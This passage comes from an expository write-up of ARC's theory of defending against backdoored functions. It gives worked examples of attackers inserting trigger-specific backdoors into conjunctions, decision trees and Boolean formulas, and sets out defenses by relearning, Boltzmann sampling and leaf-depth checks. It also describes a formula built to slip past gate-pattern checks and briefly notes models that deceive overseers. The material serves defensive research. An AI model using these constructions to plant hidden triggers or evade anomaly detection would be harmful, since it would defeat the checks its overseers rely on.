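examples are enough. With n = 20 and δ = 0.1, α and β are both 1/120, and M is 4,800 × 8.476, or 40,687. The number of votes is 461, since 200·ln(10) is 460.5. The tolerance is 1/(5M), or 4.9 in a million. The defender evaluates f' about 18.8 million times.

As an example, let D be uniform over the 1,048,576 possible inputs, and let f be a conjunction that requires x₁ to be both 1 and 0, so it always answers 0. After seeing the trigger, the attacker chooses the f* that requires all 20 of the trigger's values, so f* answers 1 only on the trigger. A sample of 40,687 inputs includes the trigger about 3.8% of the time, and then the learner reproduces f* exactly and votes to accept. Otherwise every label in the sample is 0, so the learner deletes no conditions and predicts 0, which disagrees with f*(x*). So only about 18 of the 461 votes are to accept, and the defender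 rejects. When the defender receives f instead, every vote agrees with it, so there are no false alarms.

This example is so small that the defender makes about 18 times as many evaluations of f' as there are inputs, more than enough to cover every input. But even a complete table of f' would not show the outputs of f.

### What the polynomial costs

For the elimination learner, the polynomial bound on the tolerance is

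p(n, 1/δ) = (120n/δ)·(ln(2n) + ln(12/δ)).

| Variables | δ | Examples per vote | Votes | Largest tolerance | Evaluations of f' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1 | 40,687 | 461 | 4.9 in a million | 19 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | 517,390 | 922 | 0.39 in a million | 477 million |
| 100 | 0.1 | 242,060 | 461 | 0.83 in a million | 112 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,973,215 | 461 | 0.067 in a million | 1.4 billion |

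The computation is manageable, at least for a function as quick to evaluate as a conjunction, but the tolerance is harder to meet. For 20 variables, d is between 20 and 31. It cannot reach 32 because shattering 32 inputs would take 4.3 billion different conjunctions, and only about 3.5 billion exist. An unlimited defender using the original vote could therefore guarantee 90% confidence at a tolerance of 215 in a million, about 44 times larger than the polynomial-time defense's.

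Some of this gap comes from the convenient numbers in the proof. At δ = 0.1 the vote adds little. A defender who runs the elimination learner once, with α = 0.04 and β = 0.01, needs 8,295 examples and loses with probability at most 0.05 + 8,295·ε/2. This bound stays within 0.1 for ε up to 12 in a million, a higher tolerance than the proof gets with 461 votes. The vote becomes worthwhile when δ is small, because a single run must keep the probability of contamination below roughly δ, whereas each vote may be contaminated up to a fifth of the time. At δ = 0.001 the proof's settings tolerate an ε about 40 times as large as a single run does.

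The worst-case formula for M may also be too pessimistic. ARC notes that if learning works better in practice than the theory guarantees, a defense built on learning benefits too. The defender can measure this by training on a small sample of f' and comparing the hypothesis with f' on fresh inputs. The hypothesis's error against f' differs from its error against f by at most ε. For 20 variables and 2,000 examples per vote, the formula guarantees no better accuracy than a coin flip. If the defender finds that 2,000 examples are still enough for an accurate hypothesis, the tolerance rises to 100 in a million.

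In practice, the defender has no easy way to confirm that the attacker has stayed within ε. To be 95% sure that f' disagrees with f on fewer than 4.9 inputs in a million, a bank would need to check about 610,000 applications labeled by f and find no disagreements. It could instead skip the vote and learn f directly from 40,687 clean labels. In the game, an attacker who exceeds the tolerance loses by default. But a classifier that is wrong on one application in 10,000 could still harm a real bank, and the guarantee would not cover that case.

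### Does the function belong to the class?

The learner's guarantee applies only if f belongs to F. Suppose the bank's classifier was meant to approve an application if x₁ or x₂ is 1, which is not a conjunction, and D is uniform. The approved examples soon contradict all 40 conditions, and the elimination learner returns a conjunction with no conditions, which always answers 1. The defender then raises a false alarm on the quarter of ordinary inputs where x₁ and x₂ are both 0, and misses every trigger that changes the answer from 0 to 1.

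A mismatch this large is easy to notice, because the hypothesis disagrees with f' on a quarter of fresh examples. Small mismatches are more of a problem. If f follows a conjunction except on a share η of inputs, the defender will tend to flag those exceptions as triggers. The exceptions also contaminate the samples, just as the attacker's changes do. The vote still works if η + ε is below 1/(5M). A loan rule with one exception in 10,000 applications has an η about 20 times that limit.

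The proof of the corollary uses only the learner's accuracy on labels from f and the fact that f* rarely differs from f, so it doesn't need the game's requirement that f* belong to F. The defense would therefore also catch an attacker who changes f at one input in a way that no conjunction could express.

### Does the defender know the class?

To choose a learner, the defender needs to know F, or at least a learnable class that contains it. The description of f' may reveal the class, for instance if it is a plain list of conditions, but a seller could deliver the same function as compiled code. Guessing too small a class causes the false alarms described above, and guessing too large a class worsens the tolerance.

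For example, suppose the defender of a 100-variable function wants to allow for any rule that approves an application when at least one of three conjunctions holds. Any such rule is equivalent to a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause requires at least one of up to three conditions. The elimination algorithm can start with all 1,313,600 possible clauses and delete those that an approved example violates. The result may not be expressible as three conjunctions, but the corollary allows this. With 1,313,600 candidates instead of 200, the same formula gives about 3 billion examples per vote and a tolerance of about 7 in 100 billion. The defense still runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee applies only if the attacker is about 12,000 times more cautious than with a single conjunction.

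### Does the defender have inputs from D?

A PAC learner needs labeled examples, and in ordinary machine learning the labels are often hard to get. Here the defender can produce them by running f'. The bank needs only past applications, and it doesn't need to know whether the decisions on them were right.

The applications have to come from D. If the bank invented random ones, many wouldn't resemble real applications, and the tolerance doesn't restrict the attacker on inputs that D almost never produces. The backdoored function could differ from f on all of those inputs, which would contaminate nearly every sample.

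The vote also needs fresh inputs for every guess. In the 20-variable example this comes to 18.8 million applications, which a bank receiving a million a year would need almost 19 years to collect. The single run with looser settings needs 8,295, which the same bank would receive in about three days.

### Why rewriting the function does not help the attacker

The vote depends on f' only through its outputs on the sampled inputs and on x'. If two programs compute the same function, the defender's samples, hypotheses and verdict therefore have the same distribution for both. Obfuscation changes a program's text but not the function it computes, so it can't lower the defender's probability of winning. This is an inference from the proof of Corollary 5.2, and Christiano and colleagues do not state it as a theorem.

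In the attack on conjunctions, f* is a list of 20 conditions that only one input satisfies, and anyone who read the list would be suspicious. The attacker could defeat a defender who relies on reading by compiling the list into code that nobody can interpret. The elimination learner would still return the same hypotheses, and about 443 of the 461 votes would still go against f*.

However, rewriting can make f' slower. At one second per evaluation, the 18.8 million evaluations would take 217 days on one machine, though the defender could run them on many machines. The argument also requires f' to always give the same answer to the same input. A defender who has a copy of the program can ensure this by restarting it before each input. A bank that can only query the seller's server cannot ensure this, because the seller could answer large batches of queries with a different function from the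 one that customers use.

The corollary also implies that if obfuscation defeats every polynomial-time defender of a class, then no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn that class. Christiano and colleagues show, under cryptographic assumptions, that polynomial-size circuits are such a class.

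## Averaging over functions close to the suspect one

The vote uses the suspect function f' only to label examples, and builds every prediction from scratch. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe another strategy, based on earlier work by Dmitry Vaintrob, that keeps f' and looks at functions close to it. The defender can't trust f' on any single input, but knows that it differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. A function picked at random from those close to f' should therefore usually give the same answer as f. ARC judges that this works "almost as well" as relearning.

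### One random draw

Write |g − h| for the distance between two functions, the share of inputs from D on which they disagree. The defender fixes a number m and a prior P, which is a probability distribution over F chosen without looking at f'. They then draw one function h with probability

Q(h | f') = P(h) · exp(−m·|h − f'|) / C(f'),

where C(f') is the sum of P(h) · exp(−m·|h − f'|) over every h in F, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The defender rejects if h(x') differs from f'(x') and accepts otherwise.

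Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann distribution. Lecture notes from the University of Washington use the term "Gibbs hypothesis" for a function drawn from it to predict one input.

The prior gives each function's weight before the defender has seen f', and m determines how strongly the draw favors functions close to f'. At m = 0 the draw doesn't depend on f'. When m is very large the draw is almost always f' itself, so the defender accepts everything. In between, m works roughly like a sample size, because a function at distance t from f' agrees with it on m random inputs with probability (1 − t)ᵐ, which is close to exp(−mt) when t is small.

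### What the attacker can change

Suppose the attacker replaces f by an ε-valid f*. For any h, the distances |h − f| and |h − f*| differ by at most ε, by the triangle inequality. This has two effects on the probability of drawing h:

- The factor exp(−m·|h − f*|) is at most exp(mε) times exp(−m·|h − f|).
- Every term in the sum C shrinks by a factor of at most exp(mε), so C(f*) is at least exp(−mε) · C(f).

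Dividing the first by the second gives

Q(h | f*) ≤ exp(2mε) · Q(h | f).

This inequality holds for each function h separately and doesn't involve any input. For any input x, the chance that the draw gets f(x) wrong is the total probability of the functions that disagree with f at x. Each of those probabilities grows by a factor of at most exp(2mε), so their total does too. This bound holds even at x*, the input the attacker built f* around, because f* affects the draw only through its distances to other functions, and those change by at most ε.

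The defender still needs a function drawn from Q(h | f) to be accurate at x*, which requires the trigger to be random. Let A be the average distance of such a function from f. Since x* is drawn from D after the attacker has fixed f, the function is wrong at x* with probability A. So the false alarm rate is exactly A, and the miss rate is at most exp(2mε) · A. As with the vote, the guarantee fails if the attacker can choose x*.

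### A class of 202 functions

Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, and let F contain the functions that give the same answer on all inputs except at most one. F has 202 functions, and d = 3. Let P be uniform, ε = 0.01 and m = 1/ε = 100. The attacker chooses f to be the function that always answers 0 and, after seeing the trigger, chooses f* to be the function that answers 1 only on the trigger.

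If the defender receives f, then f has relative weight 1 and each of the 100 functions with a single 1 has weight exp(−1), or 0.368. The weights total 37.8. If the defender receives f*, then f* has weight 1, f has weight 0.368, and each of the 99 functions with its single 1 elsewhere has weight exp(−2), or 0.135. The weights total 14.8. Dividing each weight by its total gives the function's probability.

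| Function | Number | Answer at x* | Probability given f | Probability given f* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 (f) | 1 | 0 | 2.65% | 2.49% |
| 1 only at x* (f*) | 1 | 1 | 0.97% | 6.77% |
| 1 only at some other input | 99 | 0 | 96.38% together | 90.74% together |
| 1 everywhere, or everywhere but one input | 101 | 1, with one exception | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |

Given f* and x*, the defender accepts only if they draw f* itself, so they reject with probability 93.2%. Although f* is the most likely single function, the 99 others close to it together have nearly all the probability. Given f and an ordinary input, the defender raises a false alarm only if they draw the one function whose single 1 is at that input, which happens 0.97% of the time. The defender wins 96.1% of rounds against this attack.

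The probability of drawing f* rose from 0.97% to 6.77%, a factor of 6.96. The stability bound on this factor is exp(2), or 7.39, so it is nearly tight here.

Changing m shows what can go wrong on either side:

| m | False alarms | Missed triggers | Defender wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.7% | 28.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 0.99% | 1.21% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 0.97% | 6.77% | 96.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 50.0% |

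At m = 1, the functions that output 1 almost everywhere keep over a quarter of the probability, although they are far from f'. At m = 1,000, the draw reproduces f*. The best of these settings is 10 rather than 1/ε because this class has no functions at intermediate distances from f, so a loose draw does little harm here, though it does more in other classes.

The defender could also draw several functions and take a majority vote. With five draws at m = 100, the miss rate in this example falls from 6.77% to about 0.28%. The general guarantee doesn't improve in this way, since in some classes nearly every draw may be wrong on the same few inputs.

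### How accurate the draw is

To get a guarantee for every class, the defender needs an upper bound on A. Let u(h) = exp(−m·|h − f|), so that m·|h − f| = ln(1/u(h)). Then A is the prior average of u·ln(1/u), divided by m times the prior average of u. The function u·ln(1/u) is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most its value at the average u. The average of u is C(f), which gives

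A ≤ (1/m) · ln(1/C(f)).

f is at distance 0 from itself and contributes P(f) to the sum, so C(f) is at least P(f). With a uniform prior over N functions, A is therefore at most ln(N)/m. For the 202 functions above and m = 100, this bound is 5.3%, while the true value of A is 0.97%. Together with the stability bound, the 5.3% bound guarantees that the defender wins at least 77.7% of the time.

The bound ln(N)/m is wasteful when F contains many functions that hardly differ. What should matter is how many ways F can label a sample, and for m inputs this is at most (em/d)ᵈ, where e is 2.718 and m is at least d. C(f) is also at least the probability that a function drawn from P agrees with f on m random inputs. If P gives every possible labeling a fair share, that probability can't be much smaller than (d/(em))ᵈ, and the bound on A becomes

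A ≤ (d/m) · ln(em/d).

Christiano and colleagues give two priors that achieve this up to a constant factor, whichever f the attacker chooses. One is the prior that maximizes the entropy of the labelings of m random inputs, making them as unpredictable as the class allows. If some f had labelings that were rarer than average under this prior, moving a little weight onto f would raise the entropy, which would contradict the prior having maximum entropy. To sample from the other prior, the defender draws m random inputs, picks uniformly among the labelings that functions in F can produce on them, and takes any function in F that fits the chosen labeling. A badly chosen prior gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average if f itself is drawn from that prior.

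A falls as m grows, while the stability factor exp(2mε) rises exponentially once m passes 1/ε. Setting m = 1/ε keeps that factor at exp(2) and gives A ≤ dε · ln(e/(dε)). The defender then wins with probability

1 − O(dε · log(1/(dε))),

provided ε is at most 1/(2d). Anyone checking this against the appendix should know that one passage there prints the error rates as multiples of m/d instead of d/m, and that the theorem for the two special priors promises the result only "on average over P" although its proof covers every f.

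With the entropy prior, the defender loses with probability at most (1 + exp(2))/2 (about 4.2) times A, averaged over clean and backdoored rounds. For the thresholds with one flipped point, where d = 3 and ε = 0.0002, m is 5,000 and A is at most 0.51%, so the defender wins at least 97.9% of the time. The vote guarantees 99.1% on the same class. At these settings, the vote has the better guarantee whenever its own guarantee exceeds 50%.

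### Why the logarithm stays

Christiano and colleagues show that a more careful proof couldn't remove the logarithm from the bound on A, although Theorem 4.1 has none. They use a family of functions from Gentile and Helmbold's *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (1998). For a small spacing γ, this family has VC dimension at most d and contains about (1/γ)ᵈ functions, up to a constant in the exponent. Any two functions are between 2γ and Kγ apart, for some constant K.

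Suppose A ≤ γ for some f in this family. All the other functions are at least 2γ from f, so f itself must have at least half of the probability. But no function is farther than Kγ from f, so C(f) is at least exp(−Kmγ), and the probability of drawing f is at most P(f) · exp(Kmγ). Some f has a prior weight of at most 1/N, where N is the number of functions, and for that f

Kmγ ≥ ln(N/2), which is of order d · ln(1/γ).

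So γ has to be at least of order (d/m) · ln(m/d), the same as the upper bound. No choice of prior avoids this.

Christiano and colleagues explain the difference from relearning by comparing the Boltzmann draw with learning from noisy labels. A learner with clean examples can permanently discard a function after one contradiction, whereas the Boltzmann draw only reduces its weight. Gentile and Helmbold found the same kind of gap in ordinary learning, where a constant rate of wrong labels increases the number of examples needed for error α by a factor of log(1/α) for natural classes such as half-spaces.

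The result limits what this method of proof can show, but it doesn't mean the family is hard to defend. With m = 1/ε and a large d, the spacing 2γ is greater than ε, so the family contains no valid f* for an attacker to choose. The defender's losses on this family are all false alarms, which a larger m would remove. But the defender would then lose the stability guarantee in classes where valid backdoored functions do exist.

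### One draw against many relearned functions

The vote needs on the order of log(1/(dε)) relearned functions, while the Boltzmann strategy needs one draw. In the flipped-threshold class, with the constants from the proof, the vote needs about 1,500 functions before the exponential term falls to the size of dε.

That comparison understates the computation needed for the draw, since an exact draw requires the weight of every function in F. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions over just 100 variables. The appendix gives no running-time bound and no counterpart to the corollary that turns an efficient learner into an efficient defense. The argument that the draw takes less computation depends on approximating it.

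Variational inference, for instance, restricts the search to distributions of some convenient shape and picks the Q that minimizes

m · (average distance of Q from f') + KL(Q‖P),

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior. Without the restriction on shape, the minimizer is exactly the Boltzmann distribution. For a neural network, Christiano and colleagues suggest a Gaussian cloud around the weights of f', in which each draw adds random noise to every weight. The defender would start from the network in hand and wouldn't have to train a new one.

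Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, fitted clouds like this to prove that trained networks with more weights than training examples would do well on new data. The bounds available at the time for such networks usually allowed an error of 100%. Starting from a trained network, they adjusted the center of the cloud and the amount of noise on each weight to keep the training error low while staying close to a fixed prior. On a two-class version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they proved that a network drawn from the cloud errs on at most 16–22% of new images. Bounds from held-out data were around 3%.

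Their results show that a trained network can sit inside a fairly wide region of networks that perform nearly as well, and that a computer can find it. They didn't test backdoors. A defense with a false alarm rate anywhere near 16% would be useless to a bank.

The stability lemma also measures distance between networks by their outputs, while a Gaussian distribution around a network measures it by weights. Two networks that agree on almost every input can have very different weights, so the distributions around f and f* may barely overlap. If the attacker makes the backdoor robust to small changes in the weights, nearly every network sampled around f* could still respond to the trigger, and the defender would accept.

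### Faults already present in the original

Christiano and colleagues nonetheless find this approach more promising than relearning for real backdoors, partly because they think its approximations may come to depend on how f' computes its answers. They also hope the approach could flag a fault that was in f from the start, or odd behavior that doesn't resemble a small random modification of a clean function. They reason that small changes in f have little effect on the distribution, so the distribution reflects what is normal under the prior more than the quirks of one function.

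This does happen in the class of 202 functions. If the original function already answers 1 at a single input a, and a customer submits a, the defender rejects it with the same 93.2% probability, because the draw depends only on the function received. This counts as a false alarm in the game, though a bank would probably want the rejection. But a vote over relearned functions would usually reject a too, since most small samples would not include it, so the Boltzmann draw has no advantage here.

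The hope about faults in f is unproven. All the guarantees above measure success by agreement with f, so they don't apply when f is at fault. ARC also doubts that regularizing in this way would catch a model that learned in training to deceive its overseers.

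## Defenses that read the function's structure

The vote and the Boltzmann draw both use only the outputs of the suspect function f'. A defender with white-box access can also examine the steps by which f' computes its answer on x'. A backdoored function must compute something unusual on the trigger, and those steps may show it. Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if it exploits the structure of f' in this way.

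A defender who only queries a suspect function can't, in general, produce a clean function faster than by learning one from random examples. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues consider a suspect function that is perfectly honest, so querying it gives the defender only correct labels on inputs of their choice. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2009 that, when the data need not fit any function in the class exactly, such queries don't help a learner that must succeed under every input distribution. This limit doesn't apply to a defender who reads the function's description.

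Mechanistic anomaly detection has a similar goal for neural networks. ARC's research now centers on mechanistic explanations of these networks, according to the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the goal as identifying when a model produces an output through an unusual internal process, without having to understand that process completely. Researchers have proved that a check of this kind works for decision trees, which are much simpler.

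### The depth of a leaf

A decision tree tests one input variable at a time. Evaluation starts at the root, goes left if the variable there is 0 and right if it is 1, and repeats this at each new node until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The size of a tree is its number of leaves.

Let F be the class of decision trees over n variables with at most s leaves, where s is polynomial in n, and let D be the uniform distribution over inputs. The depth of a leaf is the number of distinct variables tested on the path to it. A leaf at depth k fixes k bits of the input, so a random input reaches it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. An input that reaches a deep leaf has therefore followed a path that few inputs follow.

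Theorem 6.1 states that the defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε below δ²/s², by following one rule:

reject if 2^(−depth of the leaf that x' reaches in f') ≤ δ/s, and accept otherwise.

In the clean case, a random input reaches any given leaf that leads to a rejection with probability at most δ/s. There are at most s leaves, so the false alarm rate is at most δ.

In the backdoored case, consider the inputs that reach the same leaf as x* in f and also the same leaf as x* in f*. On all of them f answers f(x*) and f* answers f*(x*), which is different. These inputs therefore have total probability at most ε. An input belongs to this overlap if it matches x* on every variable that either path tests, and the number of such variables is at most the sum of the two depths. Since D is uniform, the overlap has probability at least 2 to the power of minus that sum, which gives

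2^(−depth of x* in f) · 2^(−depth of x* in f*) ≤ ε.

The trigger is a random input chosen after f, so the argument from the clean case applies to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first factor is greater than δ/s. The second factor is then less than εs/δ, which is less than δ/s because ε is below δ²/s², so the defender rejects.

The inequality means that f and f* can't both reach the trigger by a short path. For the path in f* to be short, the path in f must already have been long, so the attacker would be removing an oddity from f. As with the single-point functions, this is unlikely because the trigger is random.

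Unlike the vote, this rule depends on how the attacker writes f*, since two trees for the same function may reach x* at different depths. But the inequality holds for every tree that computes f*, so rewriting f* as another tree doesn't help the attacker. A tree gives a single answer on each leaf, so if f reaches x* by a short path, a leaf of f* that contains x* and many other inputs would make f* disagree with f too often.

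### Sixteen leaves

For s = 16 and δ = 0.1, the threshold δ/s is 1/160. Depth 7 has probability 1/128, which is above the threshold, and depth 8 has probability 1/256, which is below it. The defender therefore rejects at depth 8 or more. The guarantee holds for ε below 0.1²/16², or about 0.000039.

Suppose f is a decision tree on 20 variables that tests only x₁ and returns its value. The tree has two leaves, both at depth 1. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker replaces the leaf that x* reaches with a chain of tests, each checking whether one more variable matches x*. An input that passes every test gets the reversed answer, and any other input gets the original answer.

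Each test adds one leaf and halves the share of inputs that change. With 13 tests, f* would differ from f on one input in 16,384, or 0.000061, which is too large a share. With 14 tests, it differs on one in 32,768, or 0.000031, and has exactly 16 leaves. The attacker can therefore only just build a valid f*, but the trigger reaches its leaf at depth 15, so the defender rejects it. If the defender receives f instead, every input stops at depth 1 and there are no false alarms.

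Other clean trees do cause false alarms, though fewer than the theorem allows. A 16-leaf tree has at most 15 tests, and ten branches of depth 8 require all 15, so no more than ten branches can reach that depth. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 10/256, or 3.9%.

The tolerance shrinks with the square of the number of leaves:

| Leaves | δ | Defender rejects at depth | Tolerance must be below |
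| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.1 | 8 | 39 in a million |
| 16 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.39 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 14 | 0.01 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 17 | 0.0001 in a million |

The last row concerns only functions with at least 34 variables. With fewer, changing even one input would exceed the tolerance.

The defender counts distinct variables while evaluating f'(x'), so the check takes one evaluation and no examples. At a tolerance of 0.000039, each guess in the vote would need 5,120 evaluations before any learning could start. Christiano and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't exact, because the depth rule never draws an example. But if drawing one takes about as long as evaluating a tree, the rule is faster than any possible learner for this class. Christiano and colleagues knew of no proof that these trees can or cannot be learned in polynomial time from uniform random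 examples alone, although polynomial-time learning is possible with queries.

The rule's disadvantage is that it requires a more cautious attacker than the vote does. With 20 variables and 16 leaves, d is at least 16, because a tree that tests four variables has one leaf for each of their 16 combinations and can label those leaves in any way. It is at most 104, because there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁵ such trees. An unlimited defender using the vote could guarantee 90% confidence at a tolerance between 0.000064 and 0.0004, about 2 to 11 times larger than the rule's.

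### What happens when inputs are not uniform

The proof uses the uniform distribution to equate a leaf's depth with its rarity and to show that the overlap of two leaves has probability at least the product of their probabilities. If the bits are independent but biased, the second step still works, and the defender can replace 2^(−depth) with the leaf's actual probability. If the bits depend on each other, both steps can fail.

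For example, suppose there are 100 variables and x₁ is a fair coin flip. If x₁ is 0, all the other variables are 1. If x₁ is 1, the others are independent fair coin flips. The function f returns x₁. A trigger with x₁ = 1 has about 50 other variables equal to 1, and the attacker picks 15 of them. The backdoored function returns 0 if all 15 are 1, and 1 otherwise. It is a chain of 15 tests with 16 leaves, and it differs from f on one input in 65,536.

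The trigger reaches the leaf at the end of the chain, but so does every input with x₁ = 0, so more than half of ordinary inputs end at this leaf. A defender who rejects only rarely used leaves would accept the trigger and lose about a quarter of all rounds.

A defender who rejects deep leaves would catch this attack, but would fail under the same distribution if the attacker chose the chain of 15 tests as the original function. More than half of ordinary inputs would then reach depth 15, and the defender would reject them all. So neither version of the rule works for every D. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar approach would give fast defenses for other classes whose functions are constant on large regions, perhaps even without uniform inputs. The chain example suggests that such a defense would need to consider more than the single leaf that x' reaches.

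### Defendable but not learnable

Theorem 5.3 shows that a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. The proof uses the random oracle model, in which every program can call a public function, the oracle, that assigns each string a fixed random bit. The class has one function for each n-bit key K. On input x, the function returns the oracle's bit for K followed by x.

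When n = 10 and D is uniform, there are 1,024 functions on 1,024 inputs. Every value is an independent coin flip, so two functions usually disagree on about 512 inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given pair disagrees on a quarter of the inputs or fewer with probability at most exp(−128). Since there are only 523,776 pairs, almost certainly every pair disagrees on more than a quarter of the inputs. In that case, the attacker has no valid f* to choose for ε below 1/4, and a defender can always win by accepting every time.

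The attacker can also choose D after seeing the oracle, and may look for a distribution under which some functions nearly agree. The published proof treats D as independent of the oracle, but a counting argument covers the case where D depends on it.

1. Look for a function f and t inputs such that, for each of these inputs, some function in the class differs from f there and agrees with f on the other t − 1.
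2. This prescribes t² random bits, so any particular choice of functions and inputs succeeds with probability 2^(−t²). There are at most 2^(n(2t+1)) choices. For t = 2n + 2, the expected number of successes is below 2^(−3n), so almost certainly there are none.
3. Now suppose that a share p of triggers from D admits a valid f*. Draw 1/(2ε) inputs from D. Each such trigger in the sample comes with a function that differs from f there and, with probability at least 1/2, agrees with f on the rest of the sample.
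4. On average, at least p/(4ε) of the sampled inputs then have the property in step 1. This number must be below 2n + 2, so p is below (8n + 8)ε.

A defender who always accepts therefore loses with probability below (4n + 4)ε under any distribution, and choosing a polynomially small ε makes this bound as small as needed.

No polynomial-time learner can do well on this class. Unless it finds K, a learner has only a 50% chance of guessing the label of an input it hasn't seen. It can test keys by calling the oracle, but each test succeeds with probability about 1 in 2ⁿ. With 100-bit keys, a billion billion tests would find K with probability below one in a trillion.

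This counterexample is somewhat weak because the defender has nothing to detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a special case to each function. A description now consists of a key K, a special point z and a value y. The function returns y at z and follows K everywhere else. For any trigger x*, the attacker can keep K, make x* the special point and set y to the opposite of f(x*). The resulting f* differs from f on at most two inputs, x* and the old special point.

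The defender reads the special point from the function's description and rejects x' if it is that point. With n = 10 and D uniform, an ordinary input is the special point with probability 1 in 1,024, which is the false alarm rate. The attacker avoids detection only if the trigger is the special point of f, in which case the attacker can move the special point elsewhere. This also has probability 1 in 1,024, so the defender wins at least 1,023 rounds in 1,024.

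When n is large, a polynomial-time defender who couldn't read the description would do barely better than guessing. The examples and queries show K's behavior on other inputs, but without the key, the correct value at x' looks like a random bit. A defender who reads the description is almost always right.

If the attacker chooses a D that puts half its weight on the special point of f, this check will reject half of all ordinary inputs. To prevent this, the defender can draw 100 examples and accept x' if it is among them. A common special point will almost always be in the sample, but a valid trigger, which has probability at most ε, almost never will be. With this change, the special point causes false alarms on at most 0.37% of ordinary inputs, whatever its weight.

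Both classes rely on the oracle. A fixed table of random bits could replace it, but the table would be exponentially large, so the functions could not be evaluated in polynomial time. A pseudorandom function is a more practical substitute. It has a short key and runs quickly, and no polynomial-time observer without the key can tell its outputs from random bits. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Conjecture 5.4 is that, if one-way functions exist, some class of polynomial-time functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

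It is hard to prove because pseudorandomness is a property of a function with a random key, and it doesn't ensure that every two keys give very different functions. In the special-cased construction, for example, if K is the key of a pseudorandom function, then K together with a random special point and a random value is also the key of a pseudorandom function, because an observer will almost never query the special point. Yet two of these longer keys may give functions that differ at only one input. Christiano and colleagues think that adapting their proof might not be too hard.

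### A formula with no unusual gates

A function's description doesn't always make its special case explicit. Given a Boolean formula, which combines variables with AND, OR and NOT, a defender might evaluate it on x', note the pattern of 0s and 1s each gate receives, and reject x' if any gate's pattern is rare on random inputs.

One half of the decision tree proof carries over. A formula with G two-input gates has at most 4G patterns. If the defender rejects only when some pattern has probability at most δ/(4G), the false alarm rate is at most δ. But the other half fails, because of an example that Christiano and colleagues credit to Thomas Read. The original function is f = xₙxₙ₋₁, and the backdoored function is

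f* = (…((x₁ ∨ xₙx₂)x₂ ∨ xₙx₃)x₃ ∨ … ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁)xₙ₋₁.

The formula works in steps, starting from x₁. Step k ORs the current value with xₙxₖ, then ANDs the result with xₖ. If xₙ is 1, the value after step k is xₖ, whatever came before. If xₙ is 0, the value is 1 exactly when x₁ to xₖ are all 1. The final step therefore gives xₙ₋₁ when xₙ is 1, which matches f. When xₙ is 0, f is 0, but f* is 1 if x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are all 1. The two functions therefore differ only on the input 1…10.

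For n = 4, the formula is ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃ and the trigger is 1110. On the trigger, x₁ ∨ x₄x₂ is 1, the AND with x₂ keeps it at 1, and so do the remaining two gates on the way to the output. So f* answers 1, while x₄x₃ is 0. The formula has six gates:

| Gate | Pattern on the trigger | Share of inputs with that pattern | Rarest pattern at the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
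| b = x₁ OR a | 1, 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| c = b AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| e = x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| g = c OR e | 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| output = g AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

For every n, each input pattern at each gate has probability at least 1/8. When xₙ is 1, which happens half the time, the OR gate in step k receives xₖ₋₁ and xₖ. These are independent coin flips, so each of the four patterns occurs on at least 1/8 of all inputs. The inputs with xₙ = 1 also give the AND gate that follows three of its four patterns, each on at least 1/8 of all inputs. The fourth pattern, a 0 together with xₖ = 1, occurs when xₙ is 0 and the earlier variables are not all 1, and it also has probability at least 1/8.

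With n = 21, the formula has 57 gates and differs from f on one of about 2.1 million inputs. At δ = 0.1, the defender rejects patterns that occur with probability below 0.00044. The rarest pattern in the formula is almost 300 times more common than that, so the defender accepts the trigger.

The attacker can adapt the construction to half of all possible triggers. Negating some of the variables x₁ to xₙ₋₂ covers every trigger with xₙ₋₁ = 1 and xₙ = 0, and also swapping the last two variables covers every trigger with xₙ₋₁ = 0 and xₙ = 1. A defender who checks patterns therefore loses at least a quarter of all rounds.

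Rewriting the formula exposes the trigger. For n = 4, multiplying out the inner bracket gives

(x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ = x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂,

and the whole formula becomes

(x₁x₂ ∨ x₄x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃ = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃ = x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃.

The term x₄x₂x₃ drops out because x₄x₃ is 1 whenever x₄x₂x₃ is 1. In general, the result is x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁. The first term is 1 on the trigger, and for n = 21 it is 1 on only about one random input in a million, so the same pattern check now rejects.

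The defender could also rewrite f* as a decision tree that tests xₙ first. The trigger would then reach a leaf at depth n, and the depth rule would reject it.

Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting as a possible first step in a defense for formulas, but they don't say how to do it in general. Multiplying out can make a formula far longer, since a product of 30 brackets with two variables each expands to more than a billion terms. Converting a formula to a decision tree can have the same problem. A formula of about n² symbols can compute whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd, but a decision tree needs 2ⁿ leaves. The defender needs a fast way of rewriting that exposes the rare case in every formula the attacker might write.

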